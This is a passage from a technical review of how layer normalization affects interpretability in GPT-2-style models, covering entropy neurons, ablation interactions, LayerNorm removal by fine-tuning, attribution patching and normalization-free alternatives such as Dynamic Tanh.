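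The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, which makes the model very confident during a repeated passage. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped neuron 11.2378 during the repeat, the entropy fell by up to 70 percent. With naturally repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20 percent.

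They then traced what activates the neuron. When they forced induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's mean activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the particular tokens. Most of its direct input comes from head 11.8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, which probably pass the signal on.

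This exposes a weakness of the frozen-scale control. The activation of neuron 11.2378 depends indirectly on head 5.1. With a live scale, removing the neuron during a repeat would usually have less effect once head 5.1 is gone, so the four runs should show an interaction. With the final scale frozen, removing the neuron has little effect whether or not the head is present, and the interaction nearly disappears. A researcher who relied on the control would wrongly conclude that the interaction was spurious.

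### The same neurons without normalization

Baroni and colleagues checked the mechanism in their LN-free models, where a component cannot change the scale. They ranked the neurons in the last MLP by the length of each neuron's output vector divided by its LogitVar. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three were neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model.

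In the original model, mean-ablating each of the three neurons on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens raised the loss, most of all for neuron 3144. The effect was smaller in the control and absent in the LN-free model. Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the LN-free model, neither changed.

The neurons were almost certain to have no effect in the LN-free model, because they still write to the null space of its unembedding. The result does confirm that they have no other route to the output.

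A reader of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* had expected these neurons to disappear after enough training without normalization. The neurons survived in Baroni and colleagues' models, but the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium for only 500 steps, which may be too few for weight decay to shrink weights that no longer do anything.

The weaker effect in the control is harder to explain because that model kept its normalization. Its null space is slightly smaller than the original model's, which may be part of the reason, but Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They also found that the neurons matter much less in larger GPT-2 models.

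### Confidence after the scale becomes constant

The LN-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 in the LN-free one. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues report 0.0019 for the original model, but this is probably a typo for 0.019, since their confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error rose by about 80 percent rather than eighteenfold.

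The three neurons account for only part of this change. Ablating them in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by just over 3 percent, while the LN-free model's entropy is 11.5 percent lower. Weaker entropy neurons may account for some of the rest. Fine-tuning may too, since this comparison doesn't include the control.

Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the GPT-2 small control, which gave it the same average entropy as the LN-free model, about 2.785. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, roughly as much as before the ablation, and they conclude that more complex mechanisms contribute to the overconfidence. In GPT-2 small, losing the neurons could account for the LN-free model's lower average entropy, but it explains almost none of its additional loss.

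GPT-2 XL shows why the control matters.

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy more than removing normalization did, although only the LN-free model became less well calibrated.

Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention heads and MLPs without normalization receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty. The 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

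Normalization also limits confidence without any special neurons. A normalized stream has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain and bias, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert u_t\rVert$ plus a constant. With a fixed divisor, the logits grow with the stream and have no upper limit. On three of 10,000 sequences from the Pile, the LN-free GPT-2 XL had losses above 100,000 on individual tokens, which raised its average loss over the whole set to 130. All three contained tokens or token combinations missing from the fine-tuning text.

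### Networks that compute with normalization alone

A small example shows that division by a shared length can do more than adjust confidence. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, let a linear layer compute their difference $s$, and place it next to a constant in the vector $(s, 1)$. After division by the vector's length, the second entry is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}},$$

which is 1 if the inputs match and 0.707 if they differ. A threshold between these values tells the two cases apart, which no threshold on a weighted sum of the original inputs can do. The constant contains no information about the inputs, and the difference affects it only through the shared length.

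Winsor (2022), in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, demonstrated such computation in toy networks whose only nonlinearity was normalization. One network learned to fold up a sphere of points to separate them. Winsor also mentions that such a network can classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. Ni, Guo and colleagues, in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, proved that a network with three neurons per layer can classify any $m$ examples with any assignment of labels, if the number of normalization layers can grow in proportion to $m$.

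These results concern what normalization can compute, but a language model also has nonlinear steps in its MLPs and attention. The evidence-counting transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke trained had these other steps too, and still relied mostly on the scale.

### Side effect or trained function

Rushing and Nanda regard the rescaling that follows an ablation as a side effect of the arithmetic, while Stolfo and colleagues think the model learned to rescale through entropy neurons. These views are compatible because they concern different components, so a researcher has to decide which one fits the component being ablated.

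The share of an effect that passes through the scale cannot settle this alone. In the example with three constant vectors, $e$ affects the logit only by lengthening the stream, so its share would be 100 percent even if its length served no purpose. The share also doesn't show whether the component responds to the input. A neuron that always lengthened the stream by the same amount would act as a fixed setting, as Katz and Belinkov suspected, and mean ablation would leave its output unchanged. Mean-ablating entropy neurons does change the loss, so at least some of their influence varies from token to token.

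The best evidence that this variation has a trained function is that it helps on ordinary text. Capping neuron 11.2378 raises the loss on confident mistakes, and since capping keeps the activation at a value the model does produce, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of an unnatural intervention. The large weights are further evidence, because weight decay would have shrunk them if they did nothing useful. The net benefit is small, however, since the 0.1 percent change in GPT-2 Medium's loss is about 0.003 nats per token.

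The success of LN-free models doesn't rule out that models with LN learn to use it, because a model can use a mechanism it doesn't need. The 2025 abstract by Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The later abstract of *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* claims only that normalization is not essential for comparable performance at inference. This weaker claim fits the calibration results better.

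When an ordinary attention head, such as a name mover, changes the normalization scale, the change is probably a side effect. The head writes mainly in the direction of a token, and an unrelated vector with the same length and the same alignment with the residual stream would change the scale equally. To argue that the change is part of the head's function, a researcher would need to show that it varies with the input and improves predictions on text the model normally encounters.

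The definition of a spurious interaction also covers some of what entropy neurons do. Suppose a head is too small to change the scale, and contributes 2 to token A's logit without an entropy neuron and 1.6 with it, as in the four-token example. The four runs give an interaction of +0.4, as if the neuron were a backup for the head, and they would make it look like a backup for any other small head that promotes A. Freezing the scale reduces the interaction to zero, which is the correct result when testing whether the neuron and the head communicate. But the neuron lowers the model's confidence through this reduction from 2 to 1.6, so explaining confidence requires the result without freezing.

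## Removing layer normalization from trained models

Freezing the scales for one experiment gives the inner components inputs of a length that never occurred in training. Fine-tuning the model until it works with constant scales avoids this. In the resulting LN-free model, no component can affect another through a shared scale.

Each normalization in such a model becomes what Baroni and colleagues call FakeLN:

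$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\bar\sigma} + \beta.$$

The only change from LayerNorm is that $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number, the average scale over many tokens. This makes the step linear apart from a constant, so researchers can fold it into the next weight matrix.

### One normalization at a time

Replacing all the scales in GPT-2 small with constants at once ruins the model, and fine-tuning does not repair it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Stefan Heimersheim therefore replaced them gradually, with some fine-tuning after each replacement. The loss jumped each time, occasionally to about 20, and then recovered.

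Both studies of GPT-2 first removed the normalizations before the MLPs, starting from the lowest layer, then those before attention, and then the final one. For GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues began at step 20 of 300, left two or three steps between removals, and finished at step 104. Each step used about half a million tokens. The average scale drifts during fine-tuning, so they kept recomputing it and fixed each constant only when they removed that normalization. For GPT-2 XL, the removals ran from step 50 to step 722.

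Removing too many normalizations at once does lasting damage. In one run, Heimersheim replaced every normalization except the final one at step 50, and the loss never fell below 3.1 again. His best run, which spread the removals out, reached 3.000. A run in which every removal had its own step avoided the large spikes in loss but ended slightly higher, at 3.006.

### Queries, keys, values and the first token

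An attention head uses its normalized input to compute queries and keys, which determine how much the head takes from each position, and values, which determine what it copies from there. GPT-2 normalizes the input once for both purposes. The removal procedure separates the two, so that it can replace normalization with a constant scale for the queries and keys first and for the values later.

Removing the value normalizations requires more care. Heimersheim found that fine-tuning was more stable when he removed them later. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, gradients exploded most often while the value normalizations were being removed. In some runs, they could remove the query-key or MLP normalizations from all layers at once, but they always had to leave gaps between layers when removing the value normalizations.

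Neither study explains the difference, but it may come from how attention uses each scale. A wrong scale for queries and keys makes attention too sharp or too even, but the attention weights still sum to one, so the head's output is still a weighted average of ordinary value vectors. A wrong scale for the values multiplies the head's output, and the error enters the residual stream. By that stage of the procedure, most later components no longer have a scale computed from the current input, which would correct the error.

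The first token's residual stream vector is unusually long, often by nearly a factor of ten. A constant that suits other tokens would leave its normalized vector far too long, which matters because many heads attend heavily to this token. Heimersheim therefore gave the first position its own constant. He did the same for end-of-text markers on the value path, and removed these exceptions one by one near the end of fine-tuning.

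Baroni and colleagues use a single constant for all positions and add an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\bigl[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the scale at position $s$ of text $b$, measured just before the final normalization, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale in the batch, excluding first positions and end-of-text markers. The penalty covers every position, so it pushes the exceptional vectors toward the ordinary length. If ordinary scales lie within 1 of a target of 10 and the first token's scale is 100, the first token contributes 8,100 to the sum and each ordinary token at most 1. An earlier version of the procedure without this loss worked for GPT-2 small but failed for larger models.

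### The cost in prediction loss

Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Most runs took about 1,000 steps, or 500 million tokens, which is two hours on one GPU. The best run took 1,200 steps and reached a loss of 3.000. This is lower than the original model's 3.095 only because the new model had been fine-tuned on this kind of text. GPT-2 small with the same fine-tuning and its normalization intact reached 2.966.

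The model without layer normalization had a loss of 2.900 on the Pile, compared with 2.850 for the control. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, its accuracy was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the control. Using published scaling laws, Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the removal to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their filtered version of the Pile leaves out any text with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

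| GPT-2 | OpenWebText: original | Control | LN-free | Filtered Pile: original | Control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization makes the models between 0.01 and 0.07 worse than the control. Comparing them with the original models instead can understate or overstate the effect of removal. On OpenWebText, all four LN-free models beat the originals. On the filtered Pile, LN-free GPT-2 Large is 0.081 worse than the original, but the control is already 0.073 worse, so nearly all of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

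On the unfiltered Pile, LN-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.444 for the original, because a very small number of sequences had extreme losses. The median loss was 1.09 without normalization and 1.01 with it, so the typical token was hardly affected. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to this model on unusual text, and researchers using the model should check individual sequences.

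Larger models did not need proportionally more fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but used only 2.7 times as many steps of similar size. Baroni and colleagues found that more fine-tuning did not close the gap with the controls, and they infer that normalization provides a small but lasting benefit. Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 small on nearly four times as many tokens and got a gap of 0.034, half of their 0.067. The two procedures differ in other ways, so this does not refute the inference, but the size of the lasting benefit is uncertain.

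The title of the conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to small transformers, matching the softer wording of its abstract.

### Why the final normalization is harder to remove

A different procedure replaces the scales all together, but gradually. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, mix the live and the constant version of each normalization:

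$$\beta + g\,\gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma \odot (x - \bar{x}).$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, and falls smoothly to 0. The constant $c$ makes the two versions agree as closely as possible when the change begins, and $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of the gain $\gamma$. One set of models keeps only the final normalization, and another has none. The table compares the GPT-2 XL results with those of Baroni and colleagues.

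| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| LN-free, one removal at a time | 2.505 | 130.2 | 2.399 |
| Internal normalizations removed gradually | 2.514 | 2.530 | 2.384 |
| All normalizations removed gradually | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

The model without any normalization reaches a loss of 2.650 on the unfiltered Pile, so removing normalization does not inevitably cause the breakdown to 130.2. It does slightly worse on OpenWebText, and its loss on the Pile is still well above the control's.

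Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization differs from the others. While the final scale is live, lengthening the stream leaves the logits unchanged, so training gains nothing by it. With a constant scale, a longer stream means larger logits. If the correct token has probability $p$ and leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, then

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot x \le -(1-p)\,m,$$

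where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. With two tokens and $p = 0.9$, the margin is 2.20 and the right-hand side is −0.22. Stretching the stream by 1 percent then lowers the loss by about 0.002, without any better knowledge of the answer.

Without the final normalization, training can enlarge the logits by increasing the scale of the residual stream. When one team removed the normalization while training small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the logits grew rapidly, which the team called logit chasing. The growth stopped when they added a penalty that pulled the scale toward a fixed number. The penalty used by Baroni and colleagues constrains the scale less, because its target is the average of the current batch, and all the streams in a batch can grow together without increasing the penalty. This pressure toward larger logits may explain part of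 the overconfidence of LN-free models, although comparing losses cannot confirm it.

The models that keep their final normalization could be especially useful for testing interactions. Direct logit attribution is not exact in them, because the final scale still varies with the input. But freezing that one scale would remove all interactions from normalization without giving any inner component an input of the wrong length.

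### Attribution patching did not become more accurate

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the results from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation. If $a$ is a component's output and $f$ is the measured quantity, such as a logit difference, the estimate is

$$f(\text{patched}) - f(\text{corrupted}) \approx \nabla_a f(\text{corrupted}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

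This would be exact if $f$ were linear in $a$. Researchers have often blamed LayerNorm for the errors, because the gradient through it is zero in the direction of the current stream. In the earlier example, the stream $(4,3)$ gives a logit of 8. Patching the stream to $(-4,-3)$ would change the logit to −8, but the gradient predicts no change.

If LayerNorm caused most of the error in attribution patching, its estimates should be more accurate in an LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, they compared the estimates with the effects of really patching the whole residual stream at one position before each layer, a case where attribution patching works especially badly. They did the same in the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model, then calculated how much smaller the total error was at each layer in the LN-free model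 than in the control.

The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The LN-free model's errors were therefore slightly larger on average, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the other nonlinear steps. Each patched stream still passed through at least one attention layer and one MLP, which are nonlinear even without normalization.

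The result may also help explain why *RelP* estimated patching results far better than the gradient did. *RelP* changed the rules for attention and activation functions as well as for LayerNorm. If removing LayerNorm entirely makes no difference to gradient estimates, those other changes may account for most of the improvement. This is a guess, because the two experiments patched different things in models of different sizes. Fine-tuning might also have made the remaining computations more nonlinear, which would hide a benefit from removing LayerNorm's scaling.

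### First-token vectors and attention sinks

In both GPT-2 Medium and the control, the first token's residual stream vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600, mostly in the attention step of layer 3. Baroni and colleagues found that in the LN-free model its length stayed between roughly 300 and 500 through all the layers, much like that of other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but they saw the same change in runs without it. With constant scales, such a long vector would reach every later component at full length, so the model has to adapt.

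The original pattern would distort ablations at the first position. If a researcher removed the output that raises the residual stream's norm from 500 to 3,600, normalization would scale up everything else written there about sevenfold. The removed output would then appear to interact with almost any component at that position.

Researchers had linked the long vector to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, usually the first token. Baroni and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention. It fell from 55.3 percent in the original model (95 percent interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 percent in the LN-free one (42.0 to 48.5), so most of the sinks survived the loss of the long vector. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports something similar for a 1-billion-parameter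 LLaMA model with a different replacement for normalization. The largest activations shrank, while attention stayed concentrated, though less strongly.

### Circuits that a solver can check

Constant scales also make parts of a model simple enough for formal proof with a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a set of inputs or returns a counterexample. The square root and division in LayerNorm make such proofs difficult. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model the size of GPT-2 small, which he had trained with simpler attention and activation functions. The loss rose only from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

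Removing layer normalization probably raises the loss by more than this. The removal took 5,000 steps and 1.3 billion tokens of further training, and Somani compares the result with the model before that training. A control with the same extra training would probably have had a lower loss than the original model, as in the GPT-2 experiments. On WikiText-103, another text collection, the LN-free model did better than the original, which Somani partly attributes to the additional steps.

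Without a final scale, the margin between two tokens is a linear function of the residual stream. If every entry of the stream can change by up to $\epsilon$, the margin between tokens $y$ and $t$ can fall by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The choice between them is therefore safe as long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{\ell_y - \ell_t}{\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1}.$$

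Somani used this to check a circuit that determines whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quote. The circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP and head 7.11 to the logits. On 1,280 listed prompts, he proved that the circuit always gives the correct mark, is unaffected by irrelevant changes to the text, needs all three of its connections, and tolerates changes of 0.01 in every entry of the final stream.

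Somani partly built the circuit that the proof covers, replacing the learned attention pattern of head 7.11 with a short symbolic program and retraining the weights the head uses to read and write. Circuits extracted without such changes came close but did not pass. The best small circuit for quotes was wrong on one of 512 new prompts, and an exact circuit for a similar bracket task needed all 144 heads.

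Before installing any program, Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 together from the LN-free model, which still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Normalization cannot have compensated for the loss, because every scale was constant. But the result does not establish that other components acted as backups, because a correct choice requires only a positive margin, and components that add to the margin independently could keep it positive without responding to the removal.

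### Models trained without normalization

Researchers can avoid having to remove normalization from small models by training them without it from the start. Elhage and colleagues did this in their early work on transformer circuits, as did Nabeshima (2024) with TinyModel, a four-layer model of simple stories. Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to fail for larger language models, so they start from trained ones. Kanavalau and colleagues took an intermediate approach with their TinyStories models, starting training with normalization and gradually removing it. Once all normalization was gone, these models, which had 1 to 30 million parameters, had losses 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher than those of ordinary models.

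GPT-2 XL appears to be the largest language model in which researchers have replaced every normalization with a linear step. Current models are much larger, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that their tests do not cover the extreme activations in modern language models.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) compares ablations in models trained with and without normalization. Smithline and Mascioli trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Some had an ordinary MLP, and others had a mixture of experts, which sends each token through one of four smaller MLPs. With the MLP output zeroed in models without normalization, the ordinary model got 11.9 percent of the digits right and the mixture of experts got 44.3 percent. They conclude that attention does more of the computation in the mixture-of-experts model. Models trained with RMSNorm showed the same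 pattern with smaller differences, and Smithline and Mascioli describe the separation as cleaner without normalization.

Rescaling after the ablation cannot explain the smaller differences. Only a final normalization and the unembedding could come after the MLP. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which digit ranks first, and the researchers counted only top-ranked digits. The models must have learned different weights when they trained with normalization. The result is therefore evidence about how normalization affects training, not about how accurate ablations are in a model that already has it.

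### Dynamic Tanh

Another approach replaces normalization with a simpler nonlinear function. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that is fixed after training. DyT treats each coordinate of the stream separately, without computing a length or an average, so a component can no longer rescale what others wrote in other coordinates. But within each coordinate, tanh is applied to the sum of the components' contributions, so they can still interact.

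In the example with three constant vectors, the components $a$ and $b$ each write $(2,0)$, $e$ writes $(0,3)$, and the token's logit depends only on the first coordinate, with a weight of 10. For DyT, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

| | LayerNorm, live scale | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| Intact logit | 8 | 9.640 |
| Drop without a (or b) | 2.453 | 2.024 |
| Drop without a and b | 8 | 9.640 |
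| Interaction of a and b | +3.094 | +5.592 |
| Drop without e | −2 | 0 |
| Interaction of e and a | −2.453 | 0 |

DyT removes the effects of $e$, which writes to a different coordinate. But it makes $a$ and $b$ look even more like backups for each other, although neither reads the other's output. Real components usually write to most coordinates, so nearly every pair shares at least one. Linearizing DyT requires fixing a separate slope for each coordinate, whereas linearizing LayerNorm requires fixing only one number.

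DyT still helps with some kinds of analysis. *SCALAR* (2025) uses it in small language models to calculate how each input of an MLP block affects each output. LayerNorm makes these effects harder to compute because every coordinate affects every other through the scale.

Later replacements for layer normalization differ in whether they restore the shared scale. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) proposes another S-shaped curve, Derf, and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences. Derf acts on each coordinate separately, so it would give much the same result in the example. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) adjusts the range of its curve using statistics of each token's vector, so components can again affect each other through a shared number.

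A model labeled "normalization-free" may still use normalization. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the label to a 330-million-parameter model that has no learnable RMSNorm layers but still applies RMSNorm without learned gains after each attention block and normalizes its queries and keys.

### Interactions in an LN-free model's probabilities

Removing layer normalization leaves the final softmax in place. In a model with no layer normalization, two components have exactly additive effects on every logit if neither reads the other's output and no later component reads either output. Their effects on log-probability, loss and accuracy still interact.

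These interactions can change in size because LN-free models are more confident. With two tokens, the interaction in log-probability between two small contributions $a$ and $b$ to the logit difference is about $ab\,p(1-p)$. If the correct token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.09 to 0.0475, so the interaction is about half as large even if the components' outputs stay the same. A researcher who measured the interaction by the loss might attribute the difference to the removal of LayerNorm.

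### Whether a circuit carries over to the original model

The main objection to LN-free models is that fine-tuning may change the circuits that researchers want to study. Heimersheim acknowledges that nobody knows whether findings in the altered model apply to the original. He mainly recommends LN-free GPT-2 as a research subject in its own right, because a full account of any capable language model would be a major advance. The objection applies instead to using the model as a substitute for the original, which Baroni and colleagues also suggest while warning that the two are similar but not identical.

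There is some evidence that LN-free models resemble the originals. The same three confidence neurons rank highest in GPT-2 Medium and its LN-free version, and attribution patching gives very similar patterns in the different versions of GPT-2 small. But these results only show that the same components stand out, and those components could still work together differently in the two models. The confidence neurons, for example, keep their weights but lose their function when LN is removed. The LN-free models also have shorter first-token vectors and fewer attention sinks.

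A model that relied on the live scale may also have to replace it with another mechanism. The small transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke trained used the scale to double their confidence when a second piece of evidence appeared. If someone fixed the scales and fine-tuned such a model, an MLP might learn to produce the same doubling from both pieces of evidence. The LN-free model would then have a real interaction through the MLP in place of the one that came from the scale, and a researcher who studied only the altered model would describe a circuit that the original did not have.

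This risk seems smaller for a circuit that barely depends on the scale. A researcher can check for this by doing the four runs of the interaction test in the original model with frozen scales, the fine-tuned control with frozen scales, and the LN-free model. The results should be similar in all three. If the original and the control agree but the LN-free model differs, removing normalization is the likely cause. If the control already differs from the original, fine-tuning alone could have changed the circuit.
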